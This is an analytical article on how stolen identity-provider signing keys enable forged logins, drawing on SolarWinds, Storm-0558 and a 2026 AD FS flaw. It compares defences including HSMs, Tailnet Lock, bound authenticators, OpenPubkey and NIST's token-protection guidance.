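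Many organizations use Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which Microsoft supplies with Windows Server. AD FS checks users against Active Directory, the directory of accounts on a company's own network, and signs them in to applications elsewhere. In 2020 Russian intruders stole signing keys from some AD FS servers.

### The SolarWinds attacks

SolarWinds sold network management software called Orion to many US government agencies. Intruders breached the company as early as January 2019 and put a backdoor into a genuine version of Orion, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. From early 2020 they used the backdoor, among other methods, to enter the networks of agencies and companies. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the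 SVR.

The backdoor let the intruders into a victim's own network, but much of the email they wanted was in Microsoft's cloud. In some victims' networks, they gained administrator rights and copied the private key that AD FS used to sign SAML assertions. They could then sign an assertion for any employee, and Microsoft's cloud would accept it. Security researchers call this technique "Golden SAML".

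The US National Security Agency's warning *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes similar forgeries by intruders who had broken into VMware identity servers. It also says that some intruders created their own keys, or even a fake sign-on system, instead of stealing a key. Keeping the original key in an HSM would not have stopped them, because they were abusing the fifth power, deciding which verification keys count.

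According to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, the intruders also used forged tokens to add their own credentials to service principals, the accounts that programs use in Microsoft's cloud. This prepared them for a victim replacing its stolen signing key, because the added credentials would keep working.

Recovery was therefore slow. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* gave affected agencies until 16 July 2021, seven months after the first public alert, to complete the applicable steps for removing the intruders. The work included rebuilding devices and systems.

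CISA advised organizations to look for forged assertions by comparing cloud logins with the records of AD FS and the servers that run Active Directory. The comparison is reliable only if the local records are intact, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete or change them. A company should therefore copy these records to a separate system that its AD FS administrators cannot alter.

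### How many victims had forged logins

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the best-known figure in written answers published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for the Record* (2021). He said Microsoft had seen the intruders use Golden SAML to reach Office 365 accounts in 15% of the attacks it knew about. Microsoft had identified 60 cases by then, ProPublica reported in 2024, so 15% is about nine victims.

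Reuters' *Microsoft failed to shore up defenses that could have limited SolarWinds hack* (2021) reports that the intruders compromised at least nine federal agencies, counting compromises by any method. These agencies may overlap with Microsoft's nine, but Microsoft's nine could include companies, and the intruders could have entered some of the agencies' systems without forging a token.

ProPublica reported that the intruders used forged tokens to take data from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and the National Institutes of Health. It also reported that they got into dozens of Treasury Department email accounts this way, including those of the department's most senior officials.

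The total number of victims is unknown, so the figure of about nine is a minimum. Smith acknowledged that Microsoft had not identified everyone whose data the intruders saw or took. Forged logins look like genuine ones, and Microsoft's standard licences kept audit logs for only 90 days, so early evidence was often gone by the time anyone looked. GAO also found that agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence they could collect.

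Microsoft used the 15% figure to argue that customers should not prioritize defending against Golden SAML, because the intruders had used other methods 85% of the time. But a small share of victims could account for much of the damage if an intruder uses forged tokens only where the mail is especially valuable.

### Was it a flaw in AD FS?

A senior Microsoft employee had already written in a 2015 blog post that anyone who obtained the token signing certificate "could easily impersonate your ADFS server". In 2017 the security company CyberArk published a description of the attack, named it Golden SAML and released a demonstration.

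Andrew Harris, who worked on security at Microsoft, told ProPublica that he had found the problem before CyberArk published it and had pressed the company for several years to act. He proposed that customers turn off the feature that let employees reach cloud services with a single login. Employees would then have had to log in twice, and government staff could not have used their required smart cards for cloud services. By Harris's account, managers also worried about losing a large Pentagon contract. The New York Police Department took his advice. After the attacks became public, Microsoft gave Microsoft 365 customers the same advice.

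Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, which is a reason for some caution. But three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings.

Smith told the Senate that the intruders had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product, because they needed administrator rights before they could take the key. The NSA also said that these techniques did not in themselves show a flaw in the design of SAML or federation. Microsoft was right in this narrow sense, since AD FS was working as designed. But the design meant that an intruder who took over a company's own network could also log in to its cloud services as any employee. Many customers had moved their data to the cloud because they expected it to be safer there.

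Microsoft had less support for its claim that there was no evidence anyone had used Golden SAML in a real attack before SolarWinds. In *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*, the security writer Schneier quotes a longer version of the NSA's advisory, in which the agency said that intruders had known about and used this kind of forgery since at least 2017.

Smith also pointed out that customers could have kept the key in an HSM, as Microsoft and the NSA recommended. The intruders could then have signed false assertions only while they controlled the AD FS server.

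### The same key at risk in 2026

AD FS normally stores its private signing key encrypted. The decryption key is in Active Directory, in the Distributed Key Manager container. In July 2026 Microsoft disclosed that the permissions on this container could be too loose, so someone with an ordinary account might be able to read the decryption key and decrypt the signing key. Microsoft marked the flaw as already exploited by attackers.

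According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* (2026), the July update checked the permissions and logged a warning, but changed them only if an administrator turned on the repair. The 13 October update made the repair automatic. A company that installed the July update on the first day but missed the warning could have remained exposed for three more months.

The October repair can fail on systems first set up under Windows Server 2012, where AD FS may lack permission to fix the container until an administrator grants it. The repair also doesn't help if someone has already copied the key. *Actively Exploited Privilege Escalation in Microsoft Active Directory Federation Services* (2026), an advisory from the security consultancy 1898 & Co., recommends investigating who has had access to the container and planning to replace the signing certificate if the company can't rule out a theft.

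After the repair, the network's most powerful administrators still have full control of the container. They need that control to manage the system, but an intruder who gains their rights can still get the signing key, as happened in 2020. A company that wants to prevent this has to move the key into an HSM.

### A federated login uses two signatures

Many companies that run their own identity server also use Microsoft 365, Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services (AWS). They connect the two through federation, so that the cloud accepts logins from the company's server. Suppose Ana's employer runs AD FS and Ana wants to read her mail in Microsoft 365:

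1. Ana enters her email address. Entra ID finds that her employer's domain is federated and redirects her browser to the employer's AD FS server.
2. AD FS checks her password, writes an assertion and signs it with the employer's key.
3. Entra ID checks that signature against the certificate registered for the employer's domain.
4. Entra ID writes a new token for Ana and signs it with Microsoft's key.
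5. The mail system checks Microsoft's signature and opens her mailbox.

The mail system never receives the assertion that AD FS signed. A thief with the employer's key can forge the assertion in step 2, and Entra ID will exchange it for a genuine Microsoft token. The SolarWinds intruders did this. A thief with Microsoft's key can skip the first four steps and send the mail system a forged token, as Storm-0558 did in 2023. The employer's server would have no record of either forgery.

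Federation therefore does not replace Microsoft's signature with the employer's. It adds a second key, and a thief needs only one of the two.

Google Cloud and AWS work similarly. Google Cloud checks the token from the customer's server and exchanges it for a short-lived Google access token, which Google's services accept. AWS checks the customer's assertion and returns temporary credentials, including a secret key that Ana's software uses to sign each request. AWS issues these credentials and decides whether they are valid, although they are not signed tokens like Ana's. Anyone who took over the system that issues them could create credentials without involving the customer's server.

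The result is different when an application accepts the employer's tokens directly. Payroll can then check tokens with the verification key from the employer's server, without using Microsoft's key set. The table shows what a thief could do with each key, where "Microsoft's key" means the one that signs tokens for the system in question.

| What Ana uses | With the employer's key | With Microsoft's key |
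|---|---|---|
| Payroll, which accepts tokens straight from the employer's server | Thief can log in | Thief cannot log in |
| Payroll, which accepts Entra ID's tokens after a federated login | Thief can log in | Thief can log in |
| Microsoft 365 mail, after a federated login | Thief can log in | Thief can log in |
| Microsoft 365 mail, with a password that Entra ID checks itself | Thief cannot log in | Thief can log in |

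The second row assumes that payroll takes tokens from the browser instead of collecting them directly from Entra ID.

The protection in the first row covers only the payroll application, not any files that payroll keeps in Azure Storage.

An employer can also lose this protection by connecting the systems in the other direction. Keycloak, for example, can let employees log in with their Entra ID accounts and then issue its own tokens. Those tokens would carry only the employer's signature, but someone who controlled Entra ID's login service could log in to Keycloak as Ana and receive a genuine token for payroll. To keep the provider out, the employer's server has to check passwords and second factors itself.

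### Microsoft's advice to leave AD FS

Microsoft "highly recommends migrating to Microsoft Entra ID" instead of upgrading AD FS. It gave similar advice after SolarWinds, when Smith told the Senate that moving authentication to the cloud was one of the most effective ways for an organization to protect itself. Microsoft's leading theory is that Storm-0558 stole the company's consumer signing key in the same year as Smith's testimony.

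Moving from AD FS to Entra ID carries its own risk, as the 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key showed. But keeping AD FS in front of Microsoft 365 would not have protected the State Department's mail, because the mail system accepted tokens signed with the stolen key. A company that uses AD FS only to log in to Microsoft's cloud already depends on Microsoft's key. Microsoft's advice to move is sound for such a company, because moving removes one of the two keys that a thief could use.

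If an application accepts AD FS tokens directly, moving it to Entra ID exposes it for the first time to the theft of Microsoft's key. The company has to judge whether that is less likely than the theft of its own key. For a company with a small security team it probably is, but a stolen AD FS key gives access to only one organization's systems, while the key that Storm-0558 stole could give access to almost any mailbox in Exchange Online.

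The State Department would also have had to run its own mail server to avoid relying on Microsoft's key in 2023, and that would have brought other risks. In March 2021, Microsoft reported that intruders were exploiting flaws in Exchange Server, the mail software that customers run themselves. According to GAO, Microsoft estimated that about 400,000 customers were at risk.

Microsoft sells Entra ID, so its advice also serves its own interest. But CISA, which sells nothing, gave similar advice in 2024, after the theft of Microsoft's key had become public. In a passage quoted by Biometric Update, it advised federal agencies to move from federation based on their own servers to cloud services "for most access needs". CISA described four ways of using cloud identity services and said that each involved trade-offs, so an agency could reasonably keep a few applications on its own server.

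A company that leaves AD FS should also remove the federation settings from Entra ID. If it only switches off the old server, Entra ID may keep accepting the old certificate, and a thief with a copy of the key could still use it.

### Keycloak's signing keys

Keycloak is the open-source alternative for organizations that still want to run their own server. It divides users and applications into "realms", and each realm has its own signing keys. By default, Keycloak generates these keys and stores them in its database. An intruder who can read the database or a backup of it may be able to copy the keys, so the organization has to protect every backup as carefully as the server.

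An administrator can instead have Keycloak load a key from a protected file. This keeps the key out of the database, but Keycloak still loads it into memory to sign tokens, and an intruder who controls the server could copy it from there.

Keycloak has not traditionally come with a way to sign through an HSM or a cloud key management service. Developers can add one by writing an extension, but they then have to test it with each new version of Keycloak. Even with the extension, an intruder who controlled Keycloak could request signatures, and the separate secret that Keycloak uses to protect its own login cookies might not be covered. A company that needs an HSM should check what the current version supports before choosing Keycloak.

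Keycloak allows the same gradual key replacement as GKE. An administrator first adds the new key as passive, so Keycloak publishes the verification key but does not sign with the private one. Later, the administrator makes the new key active and retires the old one. After a theft, the administrator should delete the old key immediately, even though people will have to log in again.

Łaskawiec, who compared Keycloak with NIST's draft in January 2026, noted that companies can already automate this routine with a script, because Keycloak lets other programs manage its keys. He also found that a developer had submitted code for automatic replacement, which a Keycloak maintainer, Alexander Schwartz, was still commenting on in mid-February. Until its version of Keycloak includes the feature, a company must write its own script or rely on staff to remember to replace the keys. Manual replacement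 can lapse, as it did at Microsoft before the 2023 theft.

Łaskawiec also asked about cancelling individual tokens. The draft suggests publishing a list that applications can check to see whether a token is still valid. Schwartz replied that Keycloak can already end a user's session or revoke a single token, but that keeping a full history of tokens would need a lot of storage.

That objection looks weak for a single company. The company in the earlier example, with 20,000 employees who each use five applications, has about 100,000 valid tokens at any moment. At 200 bytes per record, a list of those tokens takes up about 20 megabytes. A full history of all tokens issued, at 640,000 a day, grows by about 130 megabytes daily. An ordinary server can store years of that history.

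Using the record of issued tokens is the harder part. A list of cancelled tokens does not reveal a forgery, because a token that Keycloak never issued would not be on it. To detect one, payroll would have to check whether Ana's token appears in the record of issued tokens, as Google does with its own credentials. Each application would need this extra check, and logins would fail whenever the record was unavailable. An intruder who controlled Keycloak could also add a false entry to the record.

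Łaskawiec concluded that Keycloak provides all the "building blocks" the draft requires except automatic key replacement. The operator still has to put them together. By default, Keycloak keeps the signing key in a database, and the key stays in use until the operator arranges to replace it.

### Teleport and a key in Google's KMS

Teleport, which engineers use to log in to servers and databases, has built-in KMS support. It signs certificates instead of tokens like Ana's, but its signing keys matter just as much, because anyone who can use them can impersonate Teleport's users.

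A company that runs its own copy of Teleport can have Google Cloud KMS generate the keys, store them and make every signature. Teleport then stores only an identifier for each key.

The server still needs permission to use the keys. Teleport warns that anyone with access to the server's Google service account can sign as Teleport. The recommended permissions also let this account create and destroy keys, so an intruder who took it over could forge logins, or stop all new ones by destroying the keys.

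The company also gives up one of its five powers, because Google now stores the key. This may suit a company that trusts Google's key storage more than its own server, but it does not suit one that runs Teleport itself to keep every provider out.

Teleport supports KMS keys only in its self-hosted Enterprise edition, not in the free edition or the version it hosts for customers. A company that already has Teleport keys in software must replace all of them, because the new keys have to be created in the KMS.

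### What self-hosting costs

Running an identity server requires people who are available at any hour. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs of 40 hours, before allowing for holidays and illness. Most companies instead have staff on call. This is cheaper, but an intruder who breaks in at night may have several hours before anyone looks at an alert.

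These people also need specialized knowledge. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign partner agencies, covers 17 common techniques for attacking Active Directory. A company that runs AD FS has to defend against all of them, because an intruder who takes over the directory can get the signing key.

An organization that runs its own identity server has to keep patching it. Cisco Talos (2026) counted 622 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's update for July 2026. Attackers had already exploited two of them, including the AD FS flaw, which CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with. An administrator had to spot this flaw among the hundreds of others, install the update on every AD FS server, read the log and turn on the repair. By contrast, when Mollema reported the Entra ID flaw in 2025, Microsoft fixed it for every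 customer in three days.

Sometimes there is less time to fix a flaw. ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days on Exploited PingIDM and Azure Bugs* (2026) describes an order that CISA issued on Friday, 4 December 2026, giving agencies until Monday to deal with two flaws that attackers were exploiting in PingIDM, a product for managing user accounts. Any agency running the software needed staff to work over the weekend.

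Hosted services also leave customers with work. The same order included a flaw in Azure API Management, a Microsoft cloud service. Microsoft's fix did not cancel the secrets that attackers had already stolen through the flaw, so customers had to replace them.

An organization that runs its own identity server also has to keep it available. If the server fails, people who are already logged in can usually continue until their sessions end, but nobody else can log in. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A second server helps, but it does not protect against a faulty update or an expired certificate that affects both. It also needs a signing key, so an intruder has one more machine to steal a key from.

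Federation makes outages more likely, because Ana can log in to her mail only when both her employer's server and Entra ID are working. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, she is locked out for about 17.5 hours a year. The employer should therefore keep a few administrator accounts that log in to Entra ID directly, so someone can still manage the cloud when AD FS is down. The employer would also need those accounts to shut out a thief who stole the AD FS key, since the thief can't use it to forge logins for them.

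## Requiring a second signature that the provider cannot make

When Ana's employer puts AD FS in front of Microsoft 365, a thief with either signing key can read her mail. A relying party can instead require two signatures, so that a thief needs both keys. Payroll would still check the provider's token, but it would also require a fresh signature from a key that Ana or her employer holds before opening a session.

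The provider could still lock Ana out by refusing to issue a token. But neither the provider nor someone who stole its signing key could log in as her without her signing key too. This works only if payroll gets the key that verifies her signature from somewhere other than the provider. If payroll relies on the provider's token to identify that key, a forger can name a different one.

### Either key or both

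Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a thief has a 2% chance of getting the provider's signing key and a 5% chance of getting the employer's, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that the thief can log in to payroll is:

```
Payroll accepts either key:   1 - (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%
Payroll requires both keys:   0.02 × 0.05       = 0.1%
```

With the provider's key alone, the risk would be 2%. Adding the employer's key would more than triple that risk if payroll accepted a signature from either key. Requiring both signatures would cut it to 0.1%, even though the employer's key is easier to steal than the provider's.

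The 0.1% figure holds only if a thief can't keep one stolen key while waiting for the other. But Storm-0558 may have kept Microsoft's consumer key for two years before anyone noticed. If both keys stayed in use for five years and nobody noticed a theft, the chance that thieves had both by the end would be about 2.2%. Replacing both keys every year would reduce this to about 0.5% over the five years.

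### Tailnet Lock

Tailscale sells a hosted service that connects a company's devices in a private network, or "tailnet". Each device keeps its own private key and encrypts its traffic to the others. It gets their public keys from Tailscale's coordination server, so Tailscale normally has the fifth power, deciding which keys count. According to Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock white paper*, a compromised server could distribute an attacker's key and so read or write the network's traffic.

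An optional feature, Tailnet Lock, gives this power to the customer. Each device creates an extra signing key, and the customer chooses between 2 and 20 devices whose signing keys the others will trust. Suppose Ana gets a new laptop:

1. The laptop creates its key pair. Ana logs in, and the laptop sends its public key to the coordination server.
2. The server passes the key to the other devices, which refuse to connect because the key has no signature.
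3. An administrator uses one of the trusted devices to sign the laptop's key.
4. The server distributes the signature. Each device checks it and then accepts the laptop.

Someone who forged Ana's login could complete step 1 with their own computer, but the other devices would still refuse to connect to it.

Every device keeps its own copy of the list of trusted signing keys. A trusted device must sign any change to the list, and each change includes a hash of the previous one. The coordination server delivers these changes but can't create a valid one.

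### Setting up the lock

An administrator turns on the lock from one of the trusted devices. That device then signs the keys of every device already in the network, using a list from the coordination server. An attacker's device on that list would get a signature too, so the administrator should first compare the list with the company's own inventory.

Each device also gets its first list of trusted signing keys from the server. A compromised server could include an attacker's key, but administrators can catch this by comparing the lists displayed on each device. Devices that join after setup also rely on the server for their first list, although Tailscale says customers have to trust it "only once", during setup. According to Tailscale's guide to the feature, *Tailnet Lock*, a device without permanent storage for the list has to download it again each time it starts.

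Administrators can approve new devices through Tailscale's web console, but a compromised server might show them an attacker's computer labelled as Ana's laptop. Signing a key read directly from the laptop is safer.

### Recovery

During setup, the administrator receives ten long passwords called disablement secrets. Any one of them can turn off the lock for the whole network. Tailscale shows them only once, and if the customer loses them all, administrators have to turn off the lock on each device separately.

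The customer can also have the software send an extra secret to Tailscale's support staff. This makes recovery easier but lets Tailscale turn off the lock. An older version of the guide says Tailscale could not do this undetected, but an intruder might read some traffic before anyone reacted.

The trusted devices need protection too, because an intruder who takes over one can copy its signing key and use it to admit new devices and remove the other trusted keys. To recover, the remaining trusted devices sign a new version of the list's history that leaves out the intruder's changes. This takes more co-signatures than there are stolen keys, for example four to revoke three. Two trusted devices, the minimum, may therefore be too few to recover from the theft of one key. Adding more makes recovery easier but gives an intruder more devices to attack.

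### What Tailscale can still do

Even with Tailnet Lock on, Tailscale or an intruder on its server can disrupt the network by withholding new keys or sending out a policy that blocks all connections.

The server also calculates the rules for which devices may communicate. Tailnet Lock protects the list of devices but not these rules, so a compromised server could presumably let a customer's device reach another that it should not. Customers also depend on Tailscale's software to check the signatures, so they have to trust its updates.

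### Bound authenticators

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for logins. At FAL3, the highest of its three federation assurance levels, the user has to present the provider's token and also prove to the relying party that they hold a key. One purpose is to protect against a compromised identity provider.

One way to do this is with a bound authenticator, whose verification key the relying party stores in its own record of the user's account. Suppose Ana has a USB security key:

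1. Ana uses the security key to log in to the identity provider.
2. The provider issues a token marked for use with a bound authenticator.
3. Payroll checks the token and looks up the verification key it has stored for Ana.
4. Payroll sends a random challenge, and Ana's security key signs it.
5. Payroll checks the signature and opens a session.

The security key uses different key pairs in steps 1 and 4, and the provider never sees the pair for payroll. Someone who forges the token in step 2 therefore still can't sign the challenge in step 4.

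Payroll has to enforce the extra check itself. If it asked for the security key only when a token was marked as requiring one, a forger could leave out the mark. The guidelines let a relying party require FAL3 only for sensitive actions, but if payroll required it only for changes to bank details, a forger could still read Ana's payslips.

FAL3 also allows a "holder-of-key" token, which identifies the user's key, for example by naming the certificate on a smart card. Temoshok and colleagues tell relying parties to trust this information only as much as the rest of the token. Someone forging a token could name their own certificate in it. Payroll could block this by accepting only certificates issued to Ana by an authority independent of the provider.

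### Registering and replacing the user's key

A bound authenticator protects Ana only if payroll registers the right key. The safest method is for payroll's administrator to check her identity in person and hand her the security key. The guidelines also allow users to register their own keys. In that case, payroll first accepts a token from the provider, then gives Ana at most five minutes to present her key.

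If Ana has not yet registered a key, someone who can forge her token can register one in her place. Payroll has to notify her through a separate channel, such as email. But if the same provider hosts her email, the forger might be able to read and delete the notice.

Replacing a lost key creates the same problem. A relying party may let users remove a key without presenting it, since they may no longer have it. If it was Ana's only key, payroll then treats her next key as a first registration. A forger could report her key lost and register their own. Payroll should require either a spare key that Ana registered earlier or an identity check that doesn't depend on the provider.

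Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, criticizes a companion NIST volume for a similar weakness. The volume lets users add a stronger login method after logging in with a weaker one, so an attacker who has compromised only the weaker method can add a stronger one of their own.

### Why sender-constrained tokens don't stop a forger

Some tokens already require proof that the sender has a particular key. Ordinarily, anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a way to prevent this:

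1. Ana's payroll app creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its request for a token.
2. The provider puts a hash of the app's public key in the token.
3. With each request to payroll's API, the app sends the token and a new signature covering the request's address and method, the time and a hash of the token.
4. The API checks that the signature comes from the key identified in the token.

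A thief who copies the token can't use it without the app's private key. But someone with the provider's signing key can write a new token that identifies a different key:

```
                  Genuine token        Forged token
User              user-48213           user-48213
Key identified    Ana's app            Forger's computer
Signed with       Provider's key       Provider's key
```

Both senders can prove they have the key identified in their token, so the API accepts both. It could reject the forgery if it had its own record of the key Ana's app uses, which would work much like a bound authenticator.

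Mutual TLS has the same limit. The app presents a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, and the provider puts a hash of that certificate in the token. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) allows some apps to create their own certificates for this, without an outside authority, and a forger can do the same.

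These methods are still worthwhile because intruders often steal tokens without getting the key that signs them. The September 2026 draft *OpenID Connect Key Binding 1.0* (Hardt and Heilman, 2026) extends the DPoP approach to ID tokens, again to stop theft and reuse. The provider still tells the relying party which key to expect.

### OpenPubkey and a separate cosigner

OpenPubkey gets a user's public key into an ID token without changing the provider's software. The user's program puts a hash of the key in the nonce, which the provider has to copy into the token. The provider's signature then links the user's identity to that key.

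Heilman (2023), one of OpenPubkey's creators, acknowledges in *OpenPubkey (Augmenting OpenID Connect with User held Signing Keys)* that someone who stole Google's signing key could link their own key to another user. Heilman proposes a separate service, the "MFA-Cosigner", which checks a second factor and signs its own statement about the user. If relying parties require signed statements from both Google and the cosigner, a thief needs to compromise both.

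OpenPubkey also works without the cosigner. In *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)*, Heilman describes a tool that lets engineers log in to servers with OpenPubkey and adds no trusted party besides the identity provider. Leaving out the cosigner makes the tool easier to set up, but someone with the provider's signing key could forge a login.

A malicious application could impersonate its users without stealing a signing key. *OIDC²* (2023), which proposes an alternative to OpenPubkey, points out that the application could request a token containing its own public key when a user logs in. OpenPubkey addresses this by accepting tokens only from trusted applications, but *OIDC²* argues that this places too much of a burden on users.

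The table compares the designs by where a relying party learns which extra key to trust.

| Design | Where it learns the key | What a thief with only the provider's key can do |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP or mutual TLS | The provider's token | Log in with their own key |
| OpenPubkey without a cosigner | The provider's token | Log in with their own key |
| OpenPubkey with a cosigner | The provider's token and the cosigner's statement | Not log in, if the cosigner is independent |
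| Bound authenticator | The relying party's own records | Not log in, unless they can register or replace a key |
| Tailnet Lock | A list that the customer's devices keep | Not add a device to the network |

In the last row, "the provider's key" means control of Tailscale's coordination server.

### When the two signers are not independent

The 0.1% in the earlier example depends on the two risks being independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that an intruder takes over the account of an administrator who can change both keys. The total risk rises to about 1.1%. Halving the risk to the provider's key would then reduce the total only to about 1.05%, so giving each key a different administrator would help far more.

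If payroll's administrators log in with only the provider's token, a forger can log in as one of them and replace Ana's stored key. Tailscale suggests keeping disablement secrets, which turn off the lock, in a password manager or printing them and locking them in a safe. The safe is better if the password manager accepts the provider's tokens, because a forger could log in to the password manager and get a secret.

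The two signatures may also depend on the same device. Malware on Ana's laptop can use her payroll session once she has logged in with both. If an employer manages its Tailnet Lock signing devices through the identity provider's device management service, someone who took over that service might be able to install software on those devices and copy their keys.

Recovery can be the weakest part of a system that otherwise requires two keys. If the help desk resets both Ana's password and her security key after one phone call, an impostor has to fool only one person. In a company of 20,000 people where 2% lose a security key each year (an invented rate), the help desk handles 400 lost keys a year. If it lets people log in without a key while they wait for a replacement, their accounts depend on the provider's signature alone during that time.

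## What customers can demand of a provider: the NIST draft on token keys

A customer can require a second signature only in applications whose checks it controls. It can't require one in Microsoft 365's mail system, for example, so the security of its mail depends on how well Microsoft protects its signing keys. The NIST guide *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* describes what providers should do with such keys and what customers should ask of providers. NIST published a draft in December 2025 and the final version in September 2026, and both leave the keys with the provider.

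### Origin and legal force

The guide began with Executive Order 14144 of January 2025, which directed NIST to write guidelines on how cloud providers should manage access tokens and cryptographic keys. Executive Order 14306 amended it that June but kept this instruction, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*. NIST worked on the draft with CISA and the NSA.

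Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that nearly 250 public comments shaped the final text. Google, Microsoft and Okta also contributed through a CISA programme. These companies know which rules are practical on a large platform, but they have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

The executive orders required NIST to write the guide but did not require providers to follow it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid use "MUST" throughout the draft, but only for what an organization has to do if it claims to conform. Conformance is voluntary unless a government policy, contract or grant makes it binding. The final version is also voluntary. NIST wrote it mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers, but a private company can copy its rules into a contract.

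The guide expands on IA-13, a control that NIST added to its general security catalogue in November 2023 in response to attacks on login tokens. IA-13 covers identity providers in a few sentences, with additions on protecting keys, checking tokens and managing token lifetimes. NIST expects providers that serve federal agencies to apply IA-13, so a customer can reasonably ask one of these providers how it does so.

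### Transparency and settings instead of custody

The draft gives an example of how a provider and a customer might divide the work for hosted software. The provider issues and signs tokens, runs the HSMs and keeps the infrastructure logs. The customer sets access policies, chooses second factors and monitors its own applications. Both respond to incidents.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid ask providers for transparency, meaning that a provider should explain its technology, its architecture and the data its systems generate. They also ask for configurability, so that customers can adjust security features to their own risks. They do not ask providers to let customers hold the signing key.

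Token lifetime is one such setting. The final guide limits access and identity tokens to one hour. Microsoft's default for most access tokens averages 75 minutes, but customers can now shorten it.

The draft comes closest to limiting providers' power when it recommends that they support bound authenticators for agencies that need them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect few systems to use bound authenticators, because these make logging in more cumbersome.

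Customers who leave the key with the provider need good evidence of what it does with the key.

### The rules for signing keys

US agencies rate their systems as low, moderate or high impact according to the harm a breach could do, and several of the rules depend on this rating. The table compares the draft with the final version as Mascellino describes it.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, September 2026 |
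|---|---|---|
| Storage | HSM for high impact; an HSM or other hardware protection for moderate | Hardware-backed or isolated storage for moderate and high impact |
| Signing | Hardware protection covers use of the key as well as storage | High-impact systems must sign in an isolated environment |
| Scope | The lowest reasonable level, such as one customer or a set of customers | The narrowest sensible boundary |
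| Longest use of a key | 30 days if customers share it, three months if it serves one customer, one year on premises | 90 days for high-impact systems, one year for others |

Under the final storage rule, a moderate-impact system must not keep its signing key persistently on the servers that use it. This seems to allow a server to load the key into memory briefly, as Okta's white paper suggests its servers do. A high-impact system would also have to isolate the signing itself. A customer should therefore ask both where the provider stores the key and where it signs tokens. If the customer wants an HSM, the contract should require one, because "isolated storage" can include other designs.

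The scope rule does not require a separate key for each customer. The draft's examples include a key for a "set of customers", and a provider could argue that a smaller set would be unreasonable on its platform. The final version is stricter for government systems, where a key that is valid outside a federally authorized environment must not sign tokens inside it. Microsoft's mail system broke this principle in 2023 when it accepted a consumer key for government accounts.

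Some current arrangements exceed the final time limits. Google Workspace's SAML certificates last five years. A customer that manages its own key for GKE would have to replace it by hand at least once a year, although Google advises against doing so without a specific requirement. A key that changes after 90 days, as in Okta's example, just meets the limit for high-impact systems.

### What the time limits imply about risk

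The draft allows a company's own server to use a key for about 12 times as long as a provider may use a shared one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid base the limits on the sensitivity of the data, how much the key gives access to and how exposed the key is, so the difference does not mean that NIST considers the company's server 12 times harder to break into. A thief who steals a shared key can impersonate users at many organizations, so the draft sets a shorter limit for shared keys.

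The shorter limit only partly makes up for sharing. Suppose a thief copies a key at a random moment, nobody notices, and the operator withdraws the key on schedule. On average, half the period remains:

| Key | Average time left | Customers exposed | Customer-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by 1,000 customers, replaced every 30 days | 15 days | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| One customer's key at a provider, replaced every 90 days | 45 days | 1 | 45 |
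| One company's own server, replaced every year | About 180 days | 1 | About 180 |

If shared and single-customer keys were equally likely to be stolen, the 30-day limit would bring a shared key's exposure down to that of a single-customer key only if no more than three customers shared it. But a large provider may protect its shared key much better than a small company protects its server, making theft less likely.

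The final version bases its limits on a system's impact rating instead. A provider could use a shared key for a year in a moderate-impact system, where the draft recommended 30 days. An agency that runs its own server for a high-impact system can now use a key for 90 days instead of a year. NIST had requested comments on both the length of the draft's periods and how it grouped them. A customer whose provider shares keys could still ask for the draft's 30 days, especially if the provider already replaces keys automatically.

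These limits apply only to signing, so a contract should also set a deadline for removing the verification key from the key set. Microsoft had not removed the verification key that matched the signing key Storm-0558 stole.

### Evidence a customer can obtain

A customer can check some of this without the provider's help. The header of Ana's token contains the name of its signing key. If payroll records that name with the date and saves the matching verification key, her employer can see how long the provider uses each key and when the provider removes it from the key set. This works only for tokens that the employer's own applications receive and can read.

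In the NIST draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid require providers to show how their controls match an agency's requirements and to explain how they revoke tokens. Providers and agencies must also document how widely each key is valid. A customer should therefore find all three in the provider's documents. Operators must also keep a list of the people and systems authorized to receive backup keys. A provider may refuse to show customers that list, but an independent auditor could confirm that it exists and that someone reviews it.

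Many providers also have a FedRAMP authorization, the US government's approval for using a cloud service. Private companies can take it as evidence that someone outside the provider has examined the service. But it is only a starting point, and the draft makes each agency responsible for its own risk assessment. The authorization covers only a defined set of systems. In the 2023 breach, the stolen key came from Microsoft's consumer system, which an assessor examining only the government mail service might not have looked at. A customer should ask whether any system outside the audited area can sign tokens that the audited service accepts.

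A contract can turn the guide's recommendations into obligations. For signing keys, the most useful terms would cover:

- the number of customers who share each key, and the longest time it may sign
- how quickly the provider must report a suspected theft, even before it knows which customers are affected
- how long the provider keeps records of access to the key
- the customer's right to see records of tokens issued for its users.

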